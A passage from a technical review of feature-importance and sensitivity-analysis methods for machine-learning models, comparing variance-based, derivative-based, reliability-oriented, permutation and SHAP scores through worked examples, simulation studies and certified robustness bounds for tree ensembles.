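$X_2$ exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, so the jump contributes a variance of $100 \times 0.00135 \times 0.99865 = 0.135$, about 12% of the output variance. $X_1$ contributes a variance of 1, which accounts for the other 88%. But without the jump, the output exceeds 5 only if $X_1$ does, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The jump therefore causes all but about one in 4,700 of the outputs above 5. If the jump occurs at 4 instead of 3, $X_2$ accounts for only 0.3% of the variance but still causes 99% of the outputs above 5.

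Measuring lost accuracy instead of change in output doesn't help, since both rank the features the same way for a perfect model. Sampling is also a problem, because a table of 1,000 cases has about a 26% chance of containing no case with $X_2$ above 3, and both scores for $X_2$ are then zero.

*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) gives the general reason. The variance contains no information about the asymmetry or the tails of a distribution, so it gives a complete picture only of a Gaussian output. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025), Francom and Nachtsheim also list the reliance on variance as a possible disadvantage of Sobol indices, and describe an alternative that uses the whole distribution of the output. The delta index is

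$$\delta_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\left[\int \big|\pi(y) - \pi(y\mid X_j)\big|\,dy\right],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the density of the output and $\pi(y\mid X_j)$ is its density when feature $j$ is fixed. In a model of how much stress a metal bears under strain, Francom and Nachtsheim found that the choice of index altered the ranking of ten inputs. Input 6 alone explained about 70% of the variance, input 3 about 10% and input 7 about 5%. By the delta index the three were closer together, and input 7 moved up to second place.

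But using the whole distribution does not solve the problem of rare failures. In the example with the jump, the delta index of $X_2$ is only 0.003, because the index averages over all values of $X_2$, and for 99.9% of them fixing $X_2$ hardly changes the distribution of the output. The delta index of $X_1$ is 1, the maximum, because fixing $X_1$ leaves only two possible outputs.

### The ranking depends on the assumed inputs

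A Sobol index depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the model. If the standard deviation of $X_3$ in the linear model rises from 1 to 1.5, its contribution to variance rises from 2.25 to 5.06 and overtakes that of $X_1$, although the model has not changed. In the example with the jump, raising the mean of $X_2$ from 0 to 1 increases its share of the variance from 12% to 69%. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) also notes that changing the distribution of individual inputs can change the order of the indices. A ranking computed from last year's loan applicants may therefore be wrong for this year's.

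Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, developed a way to check how much an index depends on this assumption without running the model again. They work with total indices:

1. Run the model on cases from the assumed distribution and compute the indices.
2. Divide the range of the inputs into boxes with a regression tree, which splits cases by one feature at a time so that outputs within a box are similar. Each box contains at least 50 cases.
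3. For each box, estimate whether making its cases slightly more common would raise or lower the chosen index.
4. Change the density in all the boxes at once, in whichever direction moves the index the same way. Try changes of several sizes and discard those that make the new estimates too noisy.
5. Recompute all the indices by giving the existing cases new weights.

The result is roughly the worst nearby distribution for that index. Hart and Gremaud repeat the search for every feature. They also run it on each index divided by the sum of all the indices, to find changes that alter the features' relative importance.

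They tried this on $1.5X_1 + 1.25X_2 + X_3$, with each feature uniform between 0 and 1. The original indices were 47%, 32% and 21%. The distribution with the largest overall effect lowered all three but kept their relative importance the same. All three can fall because reweighting can make independent features dependent, which tends to shrink total indices. A different distribution lowered the index of $X_1$ and raised the other two.

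The method gave a less reassuring result for the Lorenz system, a set of three equations describing atmospheric convection. The output was the ratio of two of the system's variables after one unit of time, and six parameters were uncertain. Two parameters had the most influence, but their indices and relative importance changed with the assumed distribution. One parameter had little influence under any distribution tested, so a modeller could safely ignore it.

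In a second version, Hart and Gremaud gave that last parameter a skewed distribution. All the indices appeared stable, but only because the tree had never split on the skewed parameter. Every box therefore included very unlikely values, where the density was close to zero. The method cannot lower a density below zero, so it could make only tiny changes. When they split the boxes on that parameter as well, the indices moved more.

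For robustness, the most serious limitation is that the new distribution can't extend beyond the range of the old one, because the existing runs include no inputs from outside that range. A manipulator or a new population may well produce such inputs. *Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces* (2020) describes an approach that is more flexible but takes more work. It draws many possible input distributions and carries out a separate sensitivity analysis for each. Analysts can include wider distributions to study cases beyond the original range.

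### Average slopes, for small errors

If the concern is a small error in a feature, a natural measure is the slope of the output. The derivative-based measure is the average squared slope:

$$\nu_j = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right].$$

An error of $\eta$ in a feature moves the output by about $\eta$ times the slope in that feature. If the errors are independent of the inputs and have mean zero and a small variance $\tau^2$, the average squared movement is about $\tau^2\nu_j$, where $\nu_j$ is the average squared slope. In the linear model, $\nu_j$ is 4, 1 and 2.25 for the three features. If $X_3$ becomes more spread out, its contribution to the output variance grows, but $\nu_3$ stays at 2.25.

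For independent features the slope also limits the total Sobol index. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, write the bound as

$$S_j^{tot} \le \frac{C_j\,\nu_j}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The Poincaré constant $C_j$ depends only on the distribution of the feature. It is at least as large as the feature's variance, and equals the variance when the feature is normally distributed. The bound is therefore exact for a linear model with independent normal features. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends the result to averages that weight slopes more in some parts of a feature's range than in others.

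Roustant and colleagues tested the bound using 20,000 runs of a computer model of flood levels in the river Vienne. Only five of the model's 37 inputs had bounds clearly above zero.

| Input | Average squared slope $\nu$ | Bound on total index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction at river section 11 | 0.0057 | 62.5% | 45.6% |
| Slope adjustment at section 11 | 0.109 | 28.8% | 29.3% |
| Discharge | 0.000036 | 23.5% | 23.9% |
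| Friction at section 12 | 0.00027 | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Slope adjustment at section 12 | 0.0066 | 1.7% | 1.5% |

The bounds rank the five inputs in the same order as the total indices, though two bounds fall slightly below their indices because of sampling error. The raw slopes give a very different order, with discharge last, even though it explains almost a quarter of the variance. Discharge varies over a range of 300 units and the slope adjustments over a range of 6, so a one-unit change is a much smaller fraction of discharge's range. An analyst who ranks features by $\nu_j$ has to express them in comparable units first, such as the size of a typical measurement error.

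The bound can also be too loose to use. With 200 runs of their metal model, Francom and Nachtsheim obtained a bound of 1.6 for the most important input, although an index can't exceed 1. The bounds did correctly identify two inputs as irrelevant.

Neither the measure nor the bound works for a function with jumps. In the rare-failure example, the slope with respect to $X_2$ is zero everywhere except at the jump, so $\nu_2$ is zero. Roustant and colleagues require a function whose changes can be recovered by adding up its slopes. This excludes functions with jumps, including ordinary decision trees and random forests, whose outputs are flat between jumps. Francom and Nachtsheim warn that derivative-based measures work especially poorly with tree-based models. One remedy is to use finite steps, as in the Morris method, which they also describe. The method moves one input at a time by a fixed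 amount, divides the change in output by the size of the step, and reports the mean and spread of the results over many starting points.

### The worst change within a budget

Someone who manipulates a feature chooses the change that helps most. If $b_j$ is the most by which a person can alter feature $j$, the worst change for a case $x$ is

$$W_j(x) = \max_{|t|\le b_j}\big|f(x + t e_j) - f(x)\big|,$$

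where $x + t e_j$ is the same case with $t$ added to feature $j$. If people gain only from a higher output, the analyst drops the absolute value. For a linear model this measure is simply $|c_j|b_j$, as in the last row of the first table. For a yes-or-no decision, the analyst can count the cases in which some permitted change flips it.

The measure gives one number per case, and the ranking of features can depend on how the analyst combines these numbers. In the example with the jump, suppose that people want a high output and can add up to 1 to either feature. Everybody can gain 1 by changing $X_1$. Only the 2.1% of people with $X_2$ between 2 and 3 can gain anything by changing $X_2$, but each of them gains 10. $X_1$ therefore ranks first by average gain (1 versus 0.21), while $X_2$ ranks first by largest gain (10 versus 1). If people can add up to 3, about half of them can trigger the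 jump, and the average gain becomes 5 for $X_2$ and 3 for $X_1$, which reverses the ranking by average even though the model and the population are the same.

The budget therefore has to come from outside the model, for example from knowing which entries on a form a lender verifies. This measure is better suited to deliberate manipulation than output variance because it accounts for these limits. But scores for single features can understate the danger when people can change several at once. If a model approves applicants only when they meet two conditions, someone who meets neither will still be rejected after changing one, but may be approved after changing both.

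### The probability of failure

Engineers who assess dams, aircraft and power stations often care less about the spread of an output than about the chance that it exceeds a safe limit. According to Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, an ordinary sensitivity analysis of the output can be uninformative about failures, and this led to a separate field called reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis. One approach replaces the output by an indicator $I$ that equals 1 if $f(X)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is the probability of failure, the total index becomes

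$$T_j = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(I\mid X_{-j})]}{p(1-p)}.$$

In the example with the jump, a threshold of 5 gives an index of about 99.98% for $X_2$ and 0.02% for $X_1$, which correctly attributes the failures to $X_2$. This result depends on the threshold, however, since only about 6% of the outputs above 2 involve the jump.

*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) calls this target sensitivity analysis, because it concerns whether a failure occurs. The paper distinguishes it from conditional sensitivity analysis, which studies how the output varies among the failures. The two can rank the inputs in opposite orders. In the example, $X_2$ determines whether the output exceeds 5, but among the outputs that do, nearly all the variation comes from $X_1$.

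These indices also take many model runs to estimate when failures are rare. Monteiro and colleagues state that estimating a failure probability of $10^{-r}$ to within 10% by plain random sampling takes about $10^{r+2}$ model runs, or roughly 74,000 in the example. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) notes that standard estimators of the indices can be too slow to be practical, and reuses the failures already found while estimating the probability.

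A high index does not show whether a larger value of the feature makes failure more or less likely. Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, therefore change the distribution of one feature at a time and compare the failure probability before the change, $P$, with the probability after it, $P_{j\delta}$. Their index is

$$S_{j\delta} = \begin{cases} P_{j\delta}/P - 1 & \text{if } P_{j\delta}\ge P,\\ 1 - P/P_{j\delta} & \text{if } P_{j\delta} < P.\end{cases}$$

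A value of 1 means the failure probability doubles, and −1 means it halves. *Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* (2013) uses the simpler ratio $(P_{j\delta}-P)/P$.

To shift a feature's mean to $\delta$, Lemaître and colleagues choose the distribution closest to the original one among all those with that mean. It has the density

$$f_{j\delta}(x) = \frac{e^{\lambda x} f_j(x)}{E[e^{\lambda X_j}]},$$

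where $f_j$ is the original density and the number $\lambda$ is set to give the required mean. A normal distribution simply slides along, while a uniform one piles up towards one end of its range. No new model runs are necessary, because the analyst can weight each failure already observed by $f_{j\delta}(x)/f_j(x)$.

One of their examples has four independent standard normal features, and failure occurs when $X_1 - 6X_2 + 4X_3$ exceeds 16, with probability 1.4%. The fourth feature has no effect. The last column below follows from the exact formula for this simple case.

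| Feature | Share of output variance | Total index for failure | Failure probability if the mean rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 2% | 20% | 2.0% |
| $X_2$ | 68% | 94% | 0.13% |
| $X_3$ | 30% | 73% | 5.0% |
| $X_4$ | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |

The total indices for failure add up to far more than 100% because a failure usually requires several features to be unfavourable at once. $X_1$ therefore matters more for failures than for the output variance, of which it accounts for 2%. The last column shows the direction of each effect. A rise in $X_2$ makes failure about ten times less likely, while a rise in $X_3$ makes it more than three times as likely.

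A flood model gave a similar result. By itself, the river's flow rate explained only 1% of the variance of the failure indicator, compared with 24% for the friction coefficient of the river bed. Yet Lemaître and colleagues found that shifting the mean of either by the same number of standard deviations changed the flood probability by a similar factor, upwards for flow and downwards for friction. Someone who relied on the 1% figure to plan for a wetter climate would badly underestimate the effect of higher flow.

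This method suits population shift, but it also requires choosing what counts as an equal change. Lemaître and colleagues consider two normal features with variance 1 and means of 1 and 10,000. A 10% rise moves the first mean by 0.1 standard deviations and the second by 1,000. In their examples, the changes also stay within each feature's original range.

A high output from a predictive model may be correct, so it is not necessarily a failure. An analyst who has the true outcomes can instead define failure as an error above some tolerance. In the linear model with the spurious weight, if the noise is normal, the error exceeds 5 in either direction in 0.6% of cases. A real rise of 1 in the mean of $X_1$ or $X_2$ does not change this percentage, but the same rise in $X_3$ increases it to 2.6%.

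## Simulations in which the right answer is known

The last two sections used formulas for models with a known mistake, such as the spurious weight on $X_3$. Fitted models also have mistakes, and with real data nobody knows all of them. In a simulation, the analyst writes the rule that generates the outcomes, fits a model to the generated cases and checks the importance scores against the rule.

### A model trained on noise

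In an early edition of Molnar's textbook, the chapter *Feature Importance* tests the extreme case in which the features are unrelated to the outcome. Molnar drew 50 features and an outcome independently at random for 200 cases, then fitted a support vector machine, a type of model flexible enough to learn accidental patterns in its training data. The mean absolute error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on new data. Always guessing the outcome's mean of zero gives an error of about 0.78, so the model had learned nothing useful.

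Molnar then computed permutation importance as a ratio of errors. On the test data, the ratios were close to 1 for all the features. On the training data, many were clearly higher, and feature X42 had the highest at 1.21. Its ratio on the test data was 1.04. Since X42 is pure noise, the extra 0.04 is due to chance. Yet a plot shows that the model's average prediction changes with X42.

The training ratio leads to the same conclusion. Shuffling a feature can't raise the absolute error of a case by more than it moves the prediction. A ratio of 1.21 on an error of 0.29 means the error rose by 0.06, so shuffling X42 must have moved the training predictions by at least 0.06 on average. If the training error had been zero, as in the earlier models that fit their data exactly, permutation importance would effectively have been a measure of change in output. With an error of 0.29, it reflects both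 change in output and loss of accuracy.

Molnar wrote in the early edition that he had no definite answer on whether to calculate feature importance from training or test data. The argument for test data is that a model's error on its training data underestimates its error on new data, so any score calculated from it is suspect. The argument for training data is that it shows which features the model depends on, whether or not they help. He added that analysts often want to train the final model on all their data, which leaves no test data. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different part of the data, would measure feature importance in other models, each fitted to only part of the data, rather than in the final model. In the 2025 edition he recommends test data.

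That is good advice for finding out which features help the model predict. But anyone who can alter X42 can change this model's predictions, even though X42's test score is almost zero. Output-based scores largely avoid the dilemma because they don't use the true outcomes, so memorised outcomes can't pass for real accuracy.

### SHAP importance and features with many values

Output-based scores also have difficulty with noise. For a single prediction, SHAP values use the Shapley rule to give each feature a positive or negative share of the gap between that prediction and the average prediction. A feature's SHAP importance is the average of its absolute SHAP values over the data, so it depends on the model's output and not on the true outcomes.

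Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, generated 120 cases with a yes-or-no outcome and five features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one version, no feature affected the outcome, and in another, only the two-category feature did, raising the chance of a yes from 35% to 65%. He fitted 100 forests of 400 trees to each version. In both, SHAP overstated the importance of uninformative features with many possible values, and in the second version this distorted the ranking. Trees are grown by searching for the split that best separates the outcomes in the training data, and a feature with many values offers more places to split, so one of them is more likely to separate the outcomes well by chance.

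Loecher's correction uses the fact that accidental patterns rarely recur in new data:

1. Split the data into two halves and fit a separate forest to each.
2. Compute the SHAP values for the second half twice, once with the forest trained on it ("in") and once with the other forest ("out").
3. For each feature, fit a line that predicts the "out" values from the "in" values.
4. Multiply the "in" values by the slope of that line.

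For a feature with a real effect, the two forests give similar SHAP values and the slope is substantial. For a noise feature, the two sets of values are nearly unrelated, so the slope is close to zero and the correction removes most of the score. In a run with 240 cases and a stronger effect, the "in" values explained 91% of the variance of the "out" values for the informative feature and at most 5% for each of the others.

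This comparison also detects overfitting for each feature separately, which overall test error can't do. Loecher points out that a few useless features often do little harm to accuracy but can make explanations very misleading. A feature with a large SHAP importance and a slope near zero resembles $X_3$ in the earlier linear model.

The strength of the correlation between "in" and "out" values, which Loecher suggests using as the warning sign, is useless for linear models, although he describes his method as suitable for any type of model. The usual SHAP value of a feature with weight $c$ is $c(x-\bar{x})$, so the values from two linear models are always perfectly correlated, even when both weights are spurious. The slope, $c_{out}/c_{in}$, is still informative.

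A larger simulation had 2,000 cases and 50 features, with between 2 and 51 possible values each. Five of the ten features with the fewest values affected the outcome, all of them weakly. Loecher measured how often a score ranks a randomly chosen relevant feature above a randomly chosen irrelevant one; guessing would achieve 50%. Corrected SHAP importance reached 89%. Ordinary SHAP importance, the usual output-based score, reached 66%, about as poor as the 65% for permutation importance, the usual performance-based score. The default score in most random forest software, which adds up how much each feature's splits improve the fit to the training data, reached 10%. The design especially penalises scores that favour features with many values, because all the relevant features have few.

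Loecher says that the inflation is a bias only if the analyst wants to learn about the world. The trees do use features with many categories more often, so the high scores describe the forest correctly. An auditor worried about tampering should therefore look at the uncorrected scores and use the slopes to identify which high scores are due to noise.

### Shuffling correlated features

The noise features so far were independent of the other features. When features are correlated, shuffling can also produce impossible cases, like the tall but very light person mentioned earlier. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations.

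Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, measured the effect on importance scores. (They published a revised version with Siyu Zhou in 2021.) Their outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, plus a little noise:

| Feature | $x_1$ to $x_5$ | $x_6$ | $x_7$ | $x_8$ | $x_9$ | $x_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
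| Weight | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Hooker and Mentch generated data sets of 2,000 cases and fitted a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network to each. When the features were independent, permutation importance put them in the correct order for all three models. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked these two above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same weight as $x_1$ and $x_2$, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger weight. The linear model still gave the correct order, so the distortion requires both correlated features and a flexible model. In another experiment, with 100 to 5,000 cases, larger samples removed the distortion when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

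A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome is $x_1$ plus noise, $x_2$ has no effect, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The 200 training cases lie close to the diagonal of a square, with almost none in the corners where one feature is high and the other low. Shuffling $x_2$ spreads the cases over the whole square. In these corners, each tree predicts the average outcome at one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on which feature it split on. The forest's predictions there therefore change with $x_2$, which makes $x_2$ appear important. Neural networks extrapolate less predictably. Across 100 networks fitted to such data, the predictions varied much more in the corners than near the diagonal.

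In a more reassuring simulation by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, permutation importance was close to zero for a feature that was not used to compute the outcome, even though it was correlated with other features. The simulation had 5,000 cases with ten normally distributed features, and neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.6. The outcome was $X_0 + 2X_1 - X_4^2 + X_7X_8$, and the model was gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost.

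The two results are compatible. This simulation had a weaker correlation than the example with the empty corners, and 25 times as many cases. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also prove that the estimated permutation importance of an irrelevant feature goes to zero as the sample grows, assuming the fitted model gradually stops responding to that feature even at shuffled values. Hooker and Mentch's forest still responds to $x_2$ in the empty corners.

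Cickovic and Serafino ran a test on data more like a bank's, described in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. They generated data sets with 50,000 cases and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network, and explained each with four methods, including permutation importance and SHAP. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the true weights, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a random order. They repeated this 500 times.

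With independent features, every method scored close to 1. With correlated features, the median score typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs scored below 0. Features among the three most important often dropped far down the list, while features with little or no effect rose into the top ranks. The correlations between features were modest, with a median size of about 0.2, though a few pairs were much more strongly correlated. Permutation importance and SHAP both did worse with correlated features, so switching from loss of accuracy to change in output does not solve the problem.

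But Cickovic and Serafino treat the weights in the simulated data as the truth, and a fitted model may have different ones. If a forest uses a feature's correlated neighbour as a stand-in, a score that ranks the neighbour highly counts as wrong in this test, although it describes the forest correctly. Linear regression should in theory be an exception, because with 50,000 cases its weights are close to the true ones, and shuffling recovers them even when the features are correlated. Cickovic and Serafino recommend studying a model by changing its inputs in structured "what if" scenarios, which is a more direct way to study robustness than any ranking.

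### Conditional importance as a remedy

Conditional importance avoids impossible cases by drawing a feature's new value from its distribution given the other features. This is the method that restored the link to the total Sobol index. The alternatives are to drop or shuffle the feature and then refit the model. Hooker and Mentch found that these methods gave nearly the same rankings in their simulation.

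All of them, however, reduce the scores of correlated features. Hooker and Mentch show that, for a linear model, conditional importance is proportional to the squared weight times the feature's remaining variance once the others are known. With the correlation of 0.9 in their simulation, $x_1$ keeps about a fifth of its variance. Its weight of 1 counts about as much as a weight of 0.45 on an independent feature, so it ranks below $x_7$, which has a weight of 0.5. Ranking the features by the effect of a broken sensor would give a different order, because an error in $x_1$ moves a linear model's output twice as far as the same error in $x_7$.

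Conditional importance also needs a good model of how the features depend on one another, which can be hard to obtain. However, Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that only one of the two models has to be right to recognise an irrelevant feature, either the one that predicts the outcome or the one that supplies the new values.

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for whether users of random forests need a conditional score. A tree predicts from the training cases in one of its end groups, or leaves. If a shuffled case lies far from the training cases in its leaf, the forest is extrapolating. Since shuffling any feature produces some distance, they add an artificial feature independent of all the others, refit the forest, and check whether shuffling a real feature produces larger distances than shuffling the artificial one.

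In simulations with 500 cases and eight features, the test clearly flagged two features with a correlation of 0.75. It also flagged the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are perfectly dependent but uncorrelated, so a table of correlations would have missed them. When Foote and Krizanc increased the number of features, to as many as 250 with 50 to 150 cases, all the distances became similar and the test could no longer tell dependent features from independent ones.

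Foote and Krizanc treat conditional importance as the correct answer, and one of their simulations shows how much this choice matters. The outcome is a plain sum of eight features with the same variance. Six of them form two groups of three correlated features, and the other two are independent. Measured by their weights in the sum, all eight are equally important. Permutation importance ranked the two independent features last because the forest extrapolates. Conditional importance ranked them first, as it is designed to, because with correlations of 0.75 a feature in a group of three keeps only 36% of its variance once the other two are known.

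In *One Permutation Is All You Need*, Dorador (2025) rejects the criticism of shuffling, at least for one purpose. He distinguishes between how important a feature is in the population, how easily a type of model could replace it, and how much one fitted model relies on it. For the last of these, he writes, ignoring correlation "is not a bug, but a feature", because a model already in use can't replace a lost feature with features correlated with it.

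He is right about a fault in a single column, as the earlier case of two neighbouring thermometers showed. But the scores from shuffling should not carry over to the next version of the model, especially with neural networks, because their behaviour in the corners differs so much from one fit to the next. Shuffling also covers the whole square evenly, while a real fault may produce only some of the impossible cases.

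### Dorador's fixed shift of ranks

Dorador's own score, direct variable importance, makes two changes to permutation importance. It records the change in the prediction instead of the rise in error, and it replaces the random shuffles with a single fixed rearrangement, which removes the variation between shuffles. It works like this:

1. Sort the cases by the feature in question.
2. Give each case the value that stands half the list further on, returning to the start of the list after the end.
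3. Run the model on the altered cases and average the absolute changes in its predictions.
4. Do the same for the other features, and divide the scores by their total so that they add up to 1.

If six applicants have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, moving the values by three places gives the first three applicants 40, 50 and 60 and the last three 10, 20 and 30. Dorador argues that training data is sufficient because whether a model overfits is irrelevant to how much it relies on a feature, but he used test data in his experiments to follow convention.

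He proves that the shift is optimal if the sorted list is treated as a circle, with the last place next to the first. No rearrangement can move every case by more than half the circle, and the shift moves every case by exactly that much (rounded down if the number of cases is odd). But the proof involves only places in the list, not the model, so it can't show that the resulting score is accurate.

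The score can miss a feature completely. Suppose a model forecasts bicycle rentals from the hour of the day, and its forecasts repeat every 12 hours, with equal peaks at 7:00 and 19:00. If the data cover all hours equally, the shift moves every case by 12 hours. No forecast changes, so the score is zero even though the forecasts depend entirely on the hour. Random shuffling would detect the dependence. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give a similar warning with the function $x(1-x)$, which stays the same if $x$ is replaced by $1-x$.

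The shift also favours some kinds of feature over others. For a yes-or-no feature with equal numbers of each, the shift changes every value, whereas random shuffling changes half of them on average. If only 10% of the cases are a yes, the shift changes 20% of the values and random shuffling changes 18% on average. In a linear model, the balanced feature's raw score is therefore twice as high with the shift as with random shuffling, but the rare feature's is only a ninth higher.

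A second proof does deal with accuracy. For a given feature, the fixed shift has a lower mean squared error than the average of $B$ random shuffles exactly when

$$\text{bias}_{shift}^2 < \text{bias}_{random}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score between shuffles. As $B$ grows, the last term disappears and the comparison depends only on the two biases, about which the argument from the circle reveals nothing.

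The evidence therefore has to come from simulations. Dorador ran 192 scenarios, 50 times each. The scenarios had 100, 1,000 or 10,000 cases, 10 or 100 features, low or high noise, and correlations of zero or 0.3. The outcomes were numbers or classes, and followed either a linear rule or a curved one with an interaction. The fitted models were all linear or logistic regressions, so that the true importance could be read from the model itself. They were fitted with or without a penalty that sets weak weights to zero. The next table gives the average correlation between each method's scores and the true importance. All the methods in it use squared differences, and each row covers 48 scenarios.

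| Outcome | Rise in error, 1 shuffle | Rise in error, 10 shuffles | Change in prediction, simple shift | Change in prediction, shift of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, linear rule | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Number, curved rule | 0.899 | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Class, linear rule | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Class, curved rule | 0.863 | 0.879 | 0.942 | 0.953 |

Most of the improvement in the table seems to come from measuring the change in prediction instead of the rise in error, though Dorador attributes it mainly to the single fixed rearrangement. The "simple shift" moves values by half the number of cases without sorting the cases first. Because the simulated cases are in random order, this is as good as one random shuffle. The first and third columns therefore differ only in what they measure, and going from the rise in error to the change in prediction adds 0.041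 to 0.079. Sorting the cases before shifting adds only 0.011 to 0.015. Averaging ten shuffles instead of using one adds about as little, so randomness can't have been the main weakness of permutation importance here.

The correlations for the shift of ranks rose to between 0.991 and 0.997 with absolute changes, Dorador's default, instead of squared ones. This would be expected if he measures true importance by the absolute size of the weights, because in a linear model the absolute change in the prediction is proportional to the size of the weight and the squared change to its square. The shift was also faster, taking about 25 milliseconds compared with 100 to 190 for ten shuffles.

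The largest gaps were in the difficult scenarios, such as those with few cases, many features or a lot of noise. In some classification scenarios, the correlation was below 0.40 for permutation importance but around 0.90 for the shift of ranks. The theory predicts such a gap, because a model with many features and few cases has many spurious weights, which contribute little to the rise in error on test data.

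Dorador's results are good evidence for output-based scores as a way to find out what a fitted model uses. They are much weaker evidence for the fixed shift, because the output of a linear or logistic model always moves in one direction as a feature rises. None of the 192 scenarios could therefore include a model with two daily peaks.

### Which answer counts as right

The choice of right answer can decide which kind of score does better in a simulation. Loecher, Hooker and Mentch, and Cickovic and Serafino compare the scores with the rule that generated the outcomes, while Dorador compares them with the fitted model. In the earlier linear model with the spurious weight on $X_3$, permutation importance orders the features correctly by their weights in the rule but not by their weights in the model, and output variance does the reverse.

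These studies test whether a score recovers a set of weights, which is at best an indirect test of robustness. None of them damaged features in a way that resembles a real fault and then checked whether damage to the highest-ranked features caused the most harm. A simulation could include faults, but the analyst would have to assume how often a sensor sticks, which entries applicants inflate, and whether errors in two columns tend to occur together. The result would depend on those assumptions, and only records of actual faults and population changes can show whether they are realistic.

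## Experiments that perturb trained models

Several research groups have altered the inputs of trained models, mostly using real data, until the output changed. A few compared the result with an ordinary importance score.

### Certified bounds for single features

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, studied classifiers built from many decision trees. They scale every feature to run from 0 to 1. For a case $x$ that the model correctly puts in class $y_0$, the smallest damaging change is

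$$r^* = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y_0,$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one feature. The case starts out correctly classified and its true class stays the same, so any change in the decision is also a loss of accuracy. On such a case the two kinds of importance score have nothing to disagree about.

The single-feature bound applies the same idea to one feature. It is the largest $\epsilon$ for which changing that feature by up to $\epsilon$, with all others fixed, never alters the decision. A small bound means the decision is sensitive to the feature, and a bound of 1 means that no permitted value of the feature changes this decision. The worst-change measure from the theory of robustness instead fixes the size of the perturbation and finds the largest change in output it can cause.

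Trying many changes can't establish such a bound, because a failed search doesn't prove that no damaging change exists. Chen and colleagues therefore certify it from the structure of the trees:

1. Describe each leaf of each tree as a box: the range of values that every feature must have for a case to land there.
2. Discard the leaves that a change of up to $\epsilon$ can't reach.
3. Find the combinations of leaves, one from each tree, that a single input could reach together. Their boxes must overlap. If every pair of boxes overlaps, then all of them share a common region, so checking pairs is enough.
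4. Add up the trees' votes for each possible combination. If even the worst total leaves the decision unchanged, $\epsilon$ is safe.
5. Repeat with larger or smaller values of $\epsilon$ to find the largest safe one.

Suppose a lender's model has two trees and approves an applicant if their votes add up to more than 0. The first tree votes −2 for a scaled income of at most 0.5 and +1 above that. The second votes +1.5 for an income of at most 0.4 and −1.5 above that. An applicant at 0.42 gets −3.5 and is rejected. No income can get the highest vote from both trees, which would total +2.5, because it would have to be both above 0.5 and at most 0.4. Changing the income to at most 0.4 or above 0.5 gives a total of −0.5. So the bound is 1, and changing income alone can't overturn this rejection.

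When all features can change at once, the number of combinations grows very quickly, so Chen and colleagues merge only a few trees at a time and use a safe overestimate for the rest. This makes the bound conservative. On nine standard models, the bound averaged between 66% and 100% of the exact value, and on the largest model it was about 3,000 times faster to compute. When only one feature can change, the exact value is quick to compute, because the output can change only at the trees' thresholds and testing one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds is enough.

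One experiment compared ordinary boosted trees with robustly trained ones. Robust training picks each split by how well it performs under the worst permitted change. The table gives the exact smallest damaging change, averaged over 500 cases for each of the first two data sets and 50 for each of the others.

| Data set | Test accuracy, standard | Test accuracy, robust | Smallest damaging change, standard | Smallest damaging change, robust |
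|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Diabetes | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.049 | 0.112 |
| Forest cover | 87.7% | 84.7% | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.3% | 90.3% | 0.014 | 0.091 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.011 | 0.264 |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.0028 | 0.0084 |

The two models have about the same test accuracy on the handwritten digits. But changes of about 3 grey levels out of 255 per pixel are enough to make the standard model misclassify an average digit, while the robust model still classifies it correctly after changes of up to about 67.

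### How the bounds compare with gain

For the digits, Chen and colleagues also mapped the single-pixel bounds and compared them with gain, a common importance score for trees. A feature's gain is the average improvement in fit to the training data from the splits that use it. Gain is a performance-based score, closely related to the default forest score that did worst in Loecher's simulation.

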